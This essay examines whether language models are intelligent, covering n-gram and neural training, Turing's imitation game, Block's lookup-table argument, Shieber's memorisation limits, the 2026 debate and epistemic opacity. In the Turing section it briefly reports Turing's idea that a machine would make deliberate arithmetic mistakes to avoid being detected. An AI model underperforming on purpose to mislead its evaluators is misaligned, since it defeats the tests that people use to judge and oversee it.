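# Testing whether statistical learning systems are intelligent: opacity and the "just statistics" objection

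## What statistical learning systems are and what the two questions ask

A statistical learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour mainly from data. Programmers write the general form of a calculation, and an automatic procedure fits the many numbers in it, called parameters, to examples. Such systems recognise faces, translate, predict the shapes of proteins and, in the case of language models, write prose and computer code. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), a critic of the field, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She nevertheless describes the statistical approach in much the same way, as algorithms that extract patterns from training data and use them to produce outputs for inputs that were not in the data.

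Much of what these systems do would count as intelligent in a person. People raise two objections to calling the systems intelligent. The first is that nobody can tell from a system's parameters how it reaches its results, which seems to make any claim about its intelligence hard to check. The second is that the system is "just statistics", which is taken as reason enough to reject the claim. Both objections depend on how such systems are produced.

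### Learning to predict the next word

Training repeats one small step many times. The system takes an example from the data and computes an output with its current parameters. A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. From the loss, the training procedure works out which way to nudge each parameter to shrink the error, and it nudges them all. Making the loss small is the system's objective. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers then test the system on examples kept out of the training set, because a system with enough parameters can fit its training data closely and still do badly on anything new.

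A language model is a statistical learning system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The simplest useful kind uses only the previous word. Suppose the whole training text is *the dog saw the cat and the dog ran*. Counting the word pairs gives the following:

| Word | Words that follow it | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| the | dog (twice), cat (once) | dog 2/3, cat 1/3 |
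| dog | saw (once), ran (once) | saw 1/2, ran 1/2 |
| saw | the (once) | the 1 |
| cat | and (once) | and 1 |
| and | the (once) | the 1 |

The probability of *dog* after *the* is C(the dog) / C(the), or 2/3, where C is the number of times a string appears in the training text. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of each word's probability given the word before it, so the probability of *dog ran* after *the* is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. These fractions are the model's parameters, and no other values would make the training text more probable. Counting is therefore a form of training that finds the best parameters in a single step.

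With more text, the counts become informative. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, show a table of word pairs drawn from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-guide program in Berkeley. The word *i* occurs 2,533 times and *want* comes next 827 times, a probability of 0.33. Some of the figures reflect grammar, such as the high probability of a verb after *to*. Others reflect the diners, so even a table of word pairs carries some information about things other than words. For example, *chinese* is about six times as probable as *english* after *want*.

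In the nine-word text, *ran* never follows *cat*, so counting gives the continuation *cat ran* a probability of 1/3 × 0 = 0, though any English speaker would accept the phrase. Taking more of the preceding text into account makes this problem worse. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Finding the next word by counting would require many occurrences of that exact string, and even the entire web is too small to supply good counts for whole sentences, because people keep producing new ones.

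A neural language model computes the same kind of probability instead of looking it up. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. A series of layers then revises each vector using the others. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), the vector for *bat* may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if *baseball* appears earlier in the passage. The last layer computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j.

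The numbers in the vectors and layers start at random. In next-token prediction, the loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and only 0.11 when p is 0.9, so training to reduce the loss pushes probability towards the tokens that people wrote. During training, words that occur in similar contexts tend to acquire similar vectors. A model that has learned from enough text to give *cat* and *dog* similar vectors can assign *ran* a fair probability after *the cat*, even if *the cat ran* never appeared in its training text. The model calculates this probability from a vast number of parameters and does not store it as an entry anywhere. Language models have from millions to over a trillion parameters, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

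The word-pair table and the neural network are both fitted to make the training text probable, but they do this through different mechanisms. Each parameter in the table has an obvious meaning, while almost none of the network's parameters do.

### From text predictor to agent

The first stage of training, called pretraining, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens. Early chatbots relied mostly on this stage. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) considers a model that receives the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and returns "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan wrote that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of public English text, rather than who walked on the Moon. Such a model does not hold conversations by itself, so a developer placed a short,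 hidden dialogue, invented for the purpose, before the user's question to make a helpful answer the likely continuation. Shanahan knew of later training with human feedback and judged that the result was still a model of human text, "slightly perturbed".

Developers now train models further after pretraining. They first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare or rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training makes outputs with high predicted ratings more probable. Developers can also train the model on tasks where a program can check the answer, for instance by testing whether code compiles or a mathematical solution is correct. The model produces several attempts, the program scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever led to the better ones.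 Many models also learn to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

This makes Shanahan's description less accurate. The network still computes a probability for each next token, but after training on checked answers, that probability depends on which continuations led to success as well as on how a human text would continue. It is less clear how far the later stages of training create new abilities. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with the later stages making it usable.

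Many systems of 2026 are also agents. Van Duijn and colleagues use this term for a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness builds the model's inputs, keeps records, runs the searches or programs that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back in, repeatedly and without a person guiding each step. Someone who asks whether "the AI" is intelligent may therefore mean the model alone or the whole system, and the answers could differ. Shanahan insisted on the same distinction in 2022. He argued that ascribing beliefs to the model alone was a category mistake, while ascribing them to a whole system at least made sense, though it was false for the simple chatbots of the time.

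### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

People tend to confuse intelligence with consciousness in this debate. The sense of consciousness that causes most of the trouble is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a certain state. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls this phenomenal consciousness and separates it from access consciousness, which a system has when information is available throughout it for reasoning, report and the guidance of action. Access consciousness, unlike phenomenal consciousness, is close to what many people mean by intelligence. A machine might solve hard problems without experiencing anything. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes conflating intelligence with consciousness as a persistent source of confusion, and sets out to define only intelligence.

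Understanding is narrower than intelligence in that it always has an object. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, treats it as a relation between a system and a target, so the question "does it understand?" is incomplete until the target is specified. The same system might understand English grammar but not tides. The nature of this relation is also disputed. On an ability-based account, a system understands a target if it performs well enough with it. On a model-based account, the system also needs a suitable internal representation of the target, so a machine could meet the first standard but not the second.

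The word "intelligence" has two senses. In everyday talk it is mostly comparative, as when we say that one pupil is more intelligent than another. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set that sense aside and used the word to mean something like "the possession of thought or reason". A dull person has intelligence in Block's sense, and a pocket calculator, however quick, presumably has none. People who object that a system is just statistics are usually denying that it has intelligence in Block's sense, whereas test scores measure degree. Possession and degree are not wholly separate, though. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating a cognitive capacity as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether, and they point out that such capacities vary a good deal among humans.

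Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey some twenty years ago collected more than seventy. When a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model in 2023, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. The human standard is also open to doubt. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether people's abilities are truly general.

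Several definitions of intelligence are still worth taking seriously. The best known, from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is quoted in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this definition, intelligence is a matter of degree and depends only on results. A second definition equates intelligence with generalisation, the ability to handle new cases. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* puts this in mathematical form, using a measure of the system's performance called "intelligence density". As the range of possible inputs grows without limit, the density also grows without limit if the system knows its domain, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. The intuition is that a general method can answer new questions without the extra entry that a list of stored answers would need for each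 one.

Psychologists offer a third, based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. They call what the scores share general intelligence. *Defining Intelligence* applies this idea to machines and concludes that the evidence better supports artificial achievement and expertise than artificial intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They weigh increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as people do when judging one another. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes it, the first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and leading language models already meet both. The disagreement is partly about which standard to use. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial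 Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that disputes about whether machines understand often come from different assumptions about what understanding requires, though clarifying the concepts cannot by itself settle whether a given system reasons or generalises.

The definition of intelligence also determines how much a system's mechanism matters. If intelligence is success in many environments, facts about the parameters only help predict success in environments where nobody has tested the system yet. If intelligence is generalisation, or thought and reason in Block's sense, how the system arrives at its answers may be part of what "intelligence" means.

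### Two complaints that pull apart

A process is opaque to someone who relies on it when that person does not know all the facts about it that matter for judging its results. With language models, the unknown facts may be about the training data as well as the internal computation. The first question is whether opacity makes it harder to test the claim that such a system is intelligent. The second is whether the objection "it is just statistics" counts against that claim.

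The two complaints are in tension. People who make the first think we know too little about the mechanism to say what the system's performance amounts to, while people who make the second think we know enough about it to dismiss that performance. Keller and Eisenmann, who reject the dismissal, quote a typical version from the ethicist David Leslie: language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence", and so lack the basic capacities for meaning. Someone who says this and also calls the models black boxes needs to explain how both can be true.

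The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure by which it solves it, and the physical parts that carry it out. For a language model, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, engineers understand the hardware, can write down every multiplication in the program, and chose the training objective themselves. They mostly cannot state the procedure that the fitted parameters implement. A critic can therefore consistently say that the objective is common knowledge and the procedure is not. But the critic then has to show that the objective, or some other known fact, rules out intelligence whatever the procedure turns out to be. Someone who complains of opacity has to say what fact about the procedure would make a difference, and to which definition of intelligence.

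Both questions are easy to answer for the nine-word model, because its whole mechanism fits in a table of five rows and "just statistics" describes it completely. An agent built in 2026 still computes a probability for each possible next token, and its training began with the same objective. The dispute is about what else happens when it computes those probabilities from the input text.

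## Whether behaviour alone can show that a machine is intelligent

Someone who talks with a language model sees its replies but not the computation behind them. A behavioural test likewise uses only a system's inputs and outputs. People mostly judge one another's intelligence in the same way, so it is fair to ask why this evidence should not be enough for a machine.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known behavioural test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which starts from a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later discussions use a simpler game in which the interrogator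 has to tell a machine from a person.

Typing keeps voice and appearance out of the contest, and the questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchanges, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem in 15 seconds, and takes 30 seconds to give an answer to a sum that is wrong by 100. The error may be intentional, since Turing later says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away.

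Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also wanted to allow machines into the game whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". A trained neural network fits that description, so opacity was part of the discussion from the beginning.

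Passing the imitation game might bear on intelligence in three ways. It might be what "intelligent" means, so that any machine that fails is not intelligent. It might be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so that every machine that passes is intelligent but some intelligent machines might fail. Or it might be evidence of intelligence, which can be strong even if some machines that pass are not intelligent.

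Turing thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed replacing it with the game instead of offering a definition. He also granted that a machine might lose the game because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very different from what a person does. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber concludes that Turing regarded passing as sufficient but not necessary. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) also traces the evidential reading to the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1976 that the test supplies good inductive evidence of thinking. Moor had good reason to keep the original question, because if the game has no connection with thinking, there is little reason to care whether a computer can play it.

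Turing's comparison of the game to an oral examination fits the evidential reading. He pointed out that examiners already use a version of the game to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks about the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" and suggests "a winter's day" instead. The candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the candidate has to explain why it doesn't count. A student who has only memorised answers will eventually be asked a follow-up question that those answers don't cover.

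### Block's lookup-table machine

In 1981 Ned Block set out to show that passing a behavioural test could never be sufficient for intelligence, and so could not define it. He first strengthened the behavioural definition he opposed. It relied on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, and who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and required "sensible" replies, granting for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. He required sensible replies to anything the questioner might have said, because a single conversation might go well by luck. He asked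 only for the capacity to give such replies, because a paralysed person, or one who chooses to play dumb, is intelligent without being disposed to show it.

The improved definition is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. Block's argument against it runs as follows:

1. If the definition is correct, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
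2. A machine could have the capacity merely by retrieving stored replies.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore the definition is wrong, and the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

The second premise depends on the number of possible hour-long typed conversations being finite. It is finite because English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so many of them in an hour. Suppose a large team lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. By continuing in this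 way, the machine can reply sensibly to whatever the questioner types.

Block wrote that this lookup-table machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. In a footnote he added that the machine would be just as stupid even if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. It lacks "richness" of information processing, though Block admitted that he could not say much about what richness is. The third premise therefore rests on a judgement about one extreme case, though few people dispute that judgement.

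Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. He distinguished this from the idea that an intelligent machine must work as people do. If we met Martians who behaved just like us, and psychologists then discovered that their minds worked by quite different mechanisms from ours, Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they had never been intelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of mechanism but doesn't prescribe any other.

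On Block's view, a language model is not unintelligent merely because its network of fitted parameters is unlike a brain, and the same is true of the Martians. A critic has to show that the network shares the feature that makes the lookup table stupid. Pointing to the people who wrote the training text is not enough. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, wrote that the people whose products the software aggregates are intelligent and the software is not. Block rejected the general principle behind this remark. He thought that if engineers ever made an intelligent machine, they would presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own, as a child's is despite the parents' efforts. The contributor's remark would hold for a system that only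 repeats what people wrote, so whether it holds for a language model depends on how the model produces its replies.

A behaviourist can accept that the machine is stupid and still resist the conclusion by blaming its linguistic behaviour instead of its processing. The example would then support behaviourism, because the machine's behaviour would reveal its stupidity. The behaviourist could point out that the stock of replies is fixed, so a machine stocked last year has nothing relevant to say about this morning's news. Block replied that ignorance of the news is not lack of intelligence, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard nothing for twenty-five years. He also extended the example from conversation to the senses. An intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver pictures made of a finite number of black and white dots, so the number of possible picture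 sequences in an hour would also be finite. A team could in principle list a sensible action for each sequence, and so build a robot that responds to its surroundings but still only looks things up. The behaviourist would have to find a fault in that robot's behaviour too.

### How long a memorising machine could last

Block knew that nobody could build the machine, since by his own rough estimate an hour's conversation would take about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was disputing a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Shieber agrees about the concept but asks how long any physical machine could keep up a conversation from memory.

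Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives an answer in seconds. Each character of English text carries about one bit of information, by a deliberately low estimate, so a five-letter word carries about 5 bits. People speak about 200 words a minute. Speech therefore conveys 5 × 200 / 60, or about 16.7 bits a second, a rate Shieber calls β. The number of different things a questioner could say in t seconds is then about 2^(βt), and a memorising machine needs at least one bit of storage for each. A spherical store of radius r can hold αr³ bits, where α stands for the density of storage and includes the constant for the volume of a sphere. Setting 2^(βt) equal to αr³ and solving for t gives the longest test that the machine could pass:

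t = log₂(αr³) / β

The logarithm is what defeats the machine. Doubling the store adds one bit to log₂(αr³), and one bit is 0.06 seconds of talk.

Shieber assumed that the store holds one bit per Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and he calls this density a gross overestimate. A store the size of the universe could then hold enough replies for a test of 36.6 seconds. That figure is still too high, because a reply from the far edge of such a store would take billions of years to arrive. A reply travelling at the speed of light has to reach the questioner before the test ends, so the store's radius in light-seconds can be no greater than the length of the test in seconds. With this limit, the longest possible test is about 27 seconds, and the store has a radius of about 27 light-seconds.

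| Store | Storage density | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring travel time | one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Largest store that could reply in time | one bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| The size of the Earth | one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius | one terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

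By the same formula, a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, could memorise replies to everything a questioner could say in about 2.6 seconds. A model that talks sensibly for five minutes on any subject the questioner chooses is therefore not a lookup table. It may still have memorised answers to questions people often ask, which is the problem of contamination.

The calculation concerns a machine that could answer anything, but a test only samples what it can answer. In his earlier paper, Shieber filled this gap with an analogy. If three quarters of the darts thrown at random at a board land on red, then a good deal of the board is probably red, and more darts make this more certain. Say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible exchanges. If it replies sensibly in three quarters of k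 exchanges chosen at random, the probability that a machine without the capacity would do this well is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred exchanges and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

The argument is weakest in assuming that questions are chosen at random. A questioner who keeps to topics the builder has prepared for learns little, and Shieber notes that someone who only reads the transcript cannot tell whether the questioner did this. The argument also rules out only machines that rely wholly on memory. Block himself suggested a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's and might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and distracted. Shieber claims only that Block's machine gives no practical reason to doubt that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, not that he has shown it to be sufficient.

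### What a possible machine can and cannot refute

Block and Shieber can both be right, because definitions and evidence fail in different ways. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so describing one unintelligent thing that could pass a test is enough to refute the claim that passing is the same as being intelligent. Shieber mentions monkeys at typewriters, which have a minute chance of typing an hour of brilliant conversation. Such a conversation would still be evidence of intelligence, because nobody who had just had it would seriously consider monkeys as the explanation.

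The strength of evidence depends on how probable it is under the competing hypotheses. In the language of probability,

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass, if intelligent) / P(pass, if not)

Suppose someone puts the odds at 10 to 1 against a machine being intelligent, and expects an intelligent machine to pass the test nine times in ten and an unintelligent one to pass once in a thousand. A pass is then 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 times as likely from an intelligent machine, so it moves the odds to 90 to 1 in favour. These numbers are invented, but to weaken this kind of inference, Block's example would have to raise the chance that an unintelligent machine passes, and a machine too large to fit into the universe hardly changes that chance.

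A second reply to Block is that behaviour can be evidence about some facts of internal processing, even if those facts are part of what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that intelligence requires producing sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered, correctly, that this concedes psychologism, since the amendment is a condition on internal processing. But Shieber's calculation shows that a conversation of half a minute or more, on any subject the questioner likes, is strong evidence that a machine of any buildable size meets a condition of this kind.

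The reasoning here is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A detective reasons this way when he infers a burglar from a broken window and a missing purse. When Moor defended the Turing test as evidence, the philosopher Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a particular computational procedure explained a machine's success better than thought did. Moor answered that intelligence explained the success at least as well. Much the same exchange took place in 2026 about machines that actually existed.

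### The case made in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues (two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist) argued in February 2026 that current language models have general intelligence to whatever extent individual people do. They reasoned from agreed examples, such as Einstein, imaginary aliens and oracles, rather than from a stipulated definition. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their account of how we judge other people. On this account, we infer intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". They want machines to be judged the same way.

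They place a superhuman tier of evidence, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, above the conversational and expert tiers, but do not require it because few people have achieved anything of the kind. They answer other objections similarly, arguing that slow learning does not matter because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. They also argue that a body is unnecessary, since the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. To critics who keep predicting failure just beyond the latest success, they reply that "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" are not compelling scientific theories. This complaint is fair to critics who change their standard without saying so, but it does not apply to those who have said all along that the mechanism matters.

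The lowest tier now has direct support. Johnson reports that in March 2025 another group at UC San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did actual humans. Turing's prediction required only about 30%. The result also supports Block's suspicion of human judges. If judges take a program for a human more often than they do actual people, they are relying on an idea of how humans talk that the program fits better than people do. Fitting that idea is an achievement, but not obviously the one the test was meant to measure. This is presumably why Chen and colleagues put passing the Turing test on the bottom tier and give more weight to the expert tier.

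Some of the philosophers who replied thought the problem was the notion of general intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then reject as anthropocentric the objection that some of those tasks involve a body. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question, but Conner found this argument too quick. Kenny Easwaran observed that Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title, and doubted that Turing would have shared the assumption that people have general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, goes further and calls human-level intelligence a "grab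 bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the *Nature* title is yes in one sense and no in another.

This last reply seems right as far as it goes, but even if intelligence is a tangle of abilities, behaviour can still be evidence of whether a system has each of them. Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, offered an example. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter thinks this is because judges often act on policy or political reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions is never exposed to those reasons. Another contributor asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or just ignorance. Block's reply about the news from the Middle East suggests ignorance, though a person with as much legal knowledge as these models might be expected to guess that judges have unstated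 reasons.

### Behaviour and everything else we know

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus attack behavioural evidence more directly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking statistical approximation for intelligence, and argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly outside that task. The three also describe a comparison by Loru and others of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the human raters, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their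 confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

An example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggests that behaviour can give insight into whether the processes behind it support general intelligence, although they conclude that behavioural similarity by itself gives "no insight" into this. The researchers discovered the difference between people and models by looking at more behaviour, namely confidence and its response to uncertainty, without examining a model's internals. Similarly, the way to find out that a pigeon cannot reason outside its task is to give it another task. These cases show that agreement on a narrow set of outputs is weak evidence, which is a good reason to test more widely. The standards that Quattrociocchi and colleagues set for general intelligence, such as robustness across environments and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations,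 are also mostly standards of behaviour. They judged that the systems of early 2026 fell short, and discounted proofs of some open problems in mathematics as recombinations of known techniques. That judgement was about the results of the time and does not apply to the harder problems that AI systems have solved since.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, objects that behaviour can be neither the definition nor the criterion of intelligence, whatever machines can or cannot yet do. In his view, the lookup table shows this. He also argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including information about what produced the behaviour. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that something is a piece of fruit, but someone who learned that many people had spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit would be right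 to stop trusting a glance. Similarly, Maudlin says, we know that a person answering questions has a human brain, and we know that a language model does not and that engineers built it, so it is not biased to draw different conclusions from the same answers.

The fake fruit makes it more likely that something looks like fruit without being fruit. Similarly, if an unintelligent system trained to imitate people would pass nearly half the time instead of once in a thousand, the ratio in the earlier example falls from 900 to about 2. A pass then moves the odds only from 10 to 1 against to 5 to 1 against. Maudlin is right that background knowledge can weaken the evidence from a pass in this way. Chen and colleagues cannot settle the matter by saying that we never look inside other people's heads, because we already know a good deal about them, including that they are like our own.

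But Maudlin also assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. When another participant asked whether any performance could be good enough to show intelligence by itself, he said no, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. The principle does not establish that language models are unintelligent, and neither does the lookup table, since no language model is a lookup table. He also allows that the inference from behaviour to intelligence would be much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built. Evolution is some reason to expect intelligence behind intelligent behaviour. Whether training is a weaker reason, and how much weaker, depends on what training produces.

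Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that human minds are black boxes but language models are not, because we know their operating principle, "statistical optimization of token prediction". On this account, the principle is the rival explanation of the models' behaviour, and it is enough to explain that behaviour without supposing that they understand anything. This is Stalker's 1978 reply applied to a particular procedure. It works against the lookup table, because anyone who knows how the table operates knows that every reply was stored in advance. But token prediction is the first training objective, not the procedure that the trained network follows. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, concedes as much about his own side's position, saying in remarks quoted by Johnson that people have built highly capable systems but "do not understand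 why we were successful".

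## What is hidden in a learned system and how that weakens a test

A test of a language model's intelligence is weaker when we don't know why the model works so well. How much weaker depends on which facts are missing and who lacks them.

### A definition of opacity

The definition of opacity given earlier comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements depend on the process and the person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

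The same model can be more opaque to a customer than to an engineer who assembled its training data. Opacity can also lessen with time. Humphreys remarks that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity would disappear. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the common case in which someone knows only some of the relevant facts.

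Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone who, given the sort of being they are, could not know all its relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Language models fit this description. A network that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs about two trillion additions and multiplications to produce one. Someone who checked one operation a second without stopping would need more than 60,000 years to check a single token. Boge's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* describes a still stronger kind, fundamental opacity, which applies when nobody at all could know the relevant elements.

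Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a person could verify every step of a program and still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes a similar point about a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and it would be hard to find the water's turbulence or temperature in it.

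The word "relevant" in Humphreys's definition limits how much essential opacity weakens a test. Someone who wants to know whether a model adds numbers by a general method or looks up stored sums needs a true description at the right level, but does not need to follow every multiplication, just as a doctor can take a temperature without tracking molecules. The definition does not imply that people could never have such a description, and researchers who look inside models are trying to find them.

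### Secrecy, scale and what the system has learned

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some things secret. Many people lack the expertise to understand what they are shown. And even an expert with full access has trouble with scale, because calculation over enormous numbers of variables does not match the way people reason. Disclosure would address the first problem and education the second, but the problem of scale would remain.

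Creel considers only what skilled people may not know about a system they can inspect. They may not know the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. They may know the algorithm but not how the program's code carries it out. Or they may know both but not what happened on a particular run, with particular hardware and data. For instance, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. With a neural network, it is mainly the algorithm that experts do not know.

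Boge thinks that learning systems add an uncertainty of their own. Besides not knowing how such a system works, we may not know what information it has learned to extract from the data. His example is a 2018 study by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who used a network to tell particle collisions that involved a new particle from ordinary ones. Physicists do this with quantities they calculate from the measurements, such as the mass of a short-lived particle. When the team statistically erased information about mass from the data, the network could do no better than guess. In another version of the task, they also had to erase information about the directions of the outgoing particles before the network failed. It had evidently learned to extract these quantities on its own.

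The physicists found out what their network had learned by changing the data and measuring its performance, without interpreting its parameters. Behavioural tests can therefore make a system less opaque, even though opacity can also weaken those tests.

### The rival explanations that stay open

Each kind of missing fact makes it harder to rule out a particular rival explanation of a good score.

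| Hidden fact | Main reason it stays hidden | Rival explanation of a good score |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the training data | Secrecy | The model memorised the answers |
| What procedure the network learned | Scale | The model relies on a shortcut |
| What the tested product consisted of | Secrecy | A tool, another model or a person did the work |

Companies usually keep their training data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also made several indicators stricter. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. Releasing a model's weights does not reveal its training data either. None of the sixteen notable models with downloadable weights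 covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the recipe for its data.

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these laws leave hidden the practices and reasoning that shape the systems. A summary may mention web pages and licensed books, but someone testing a model cannot tell from it whether they included a particular exam question.

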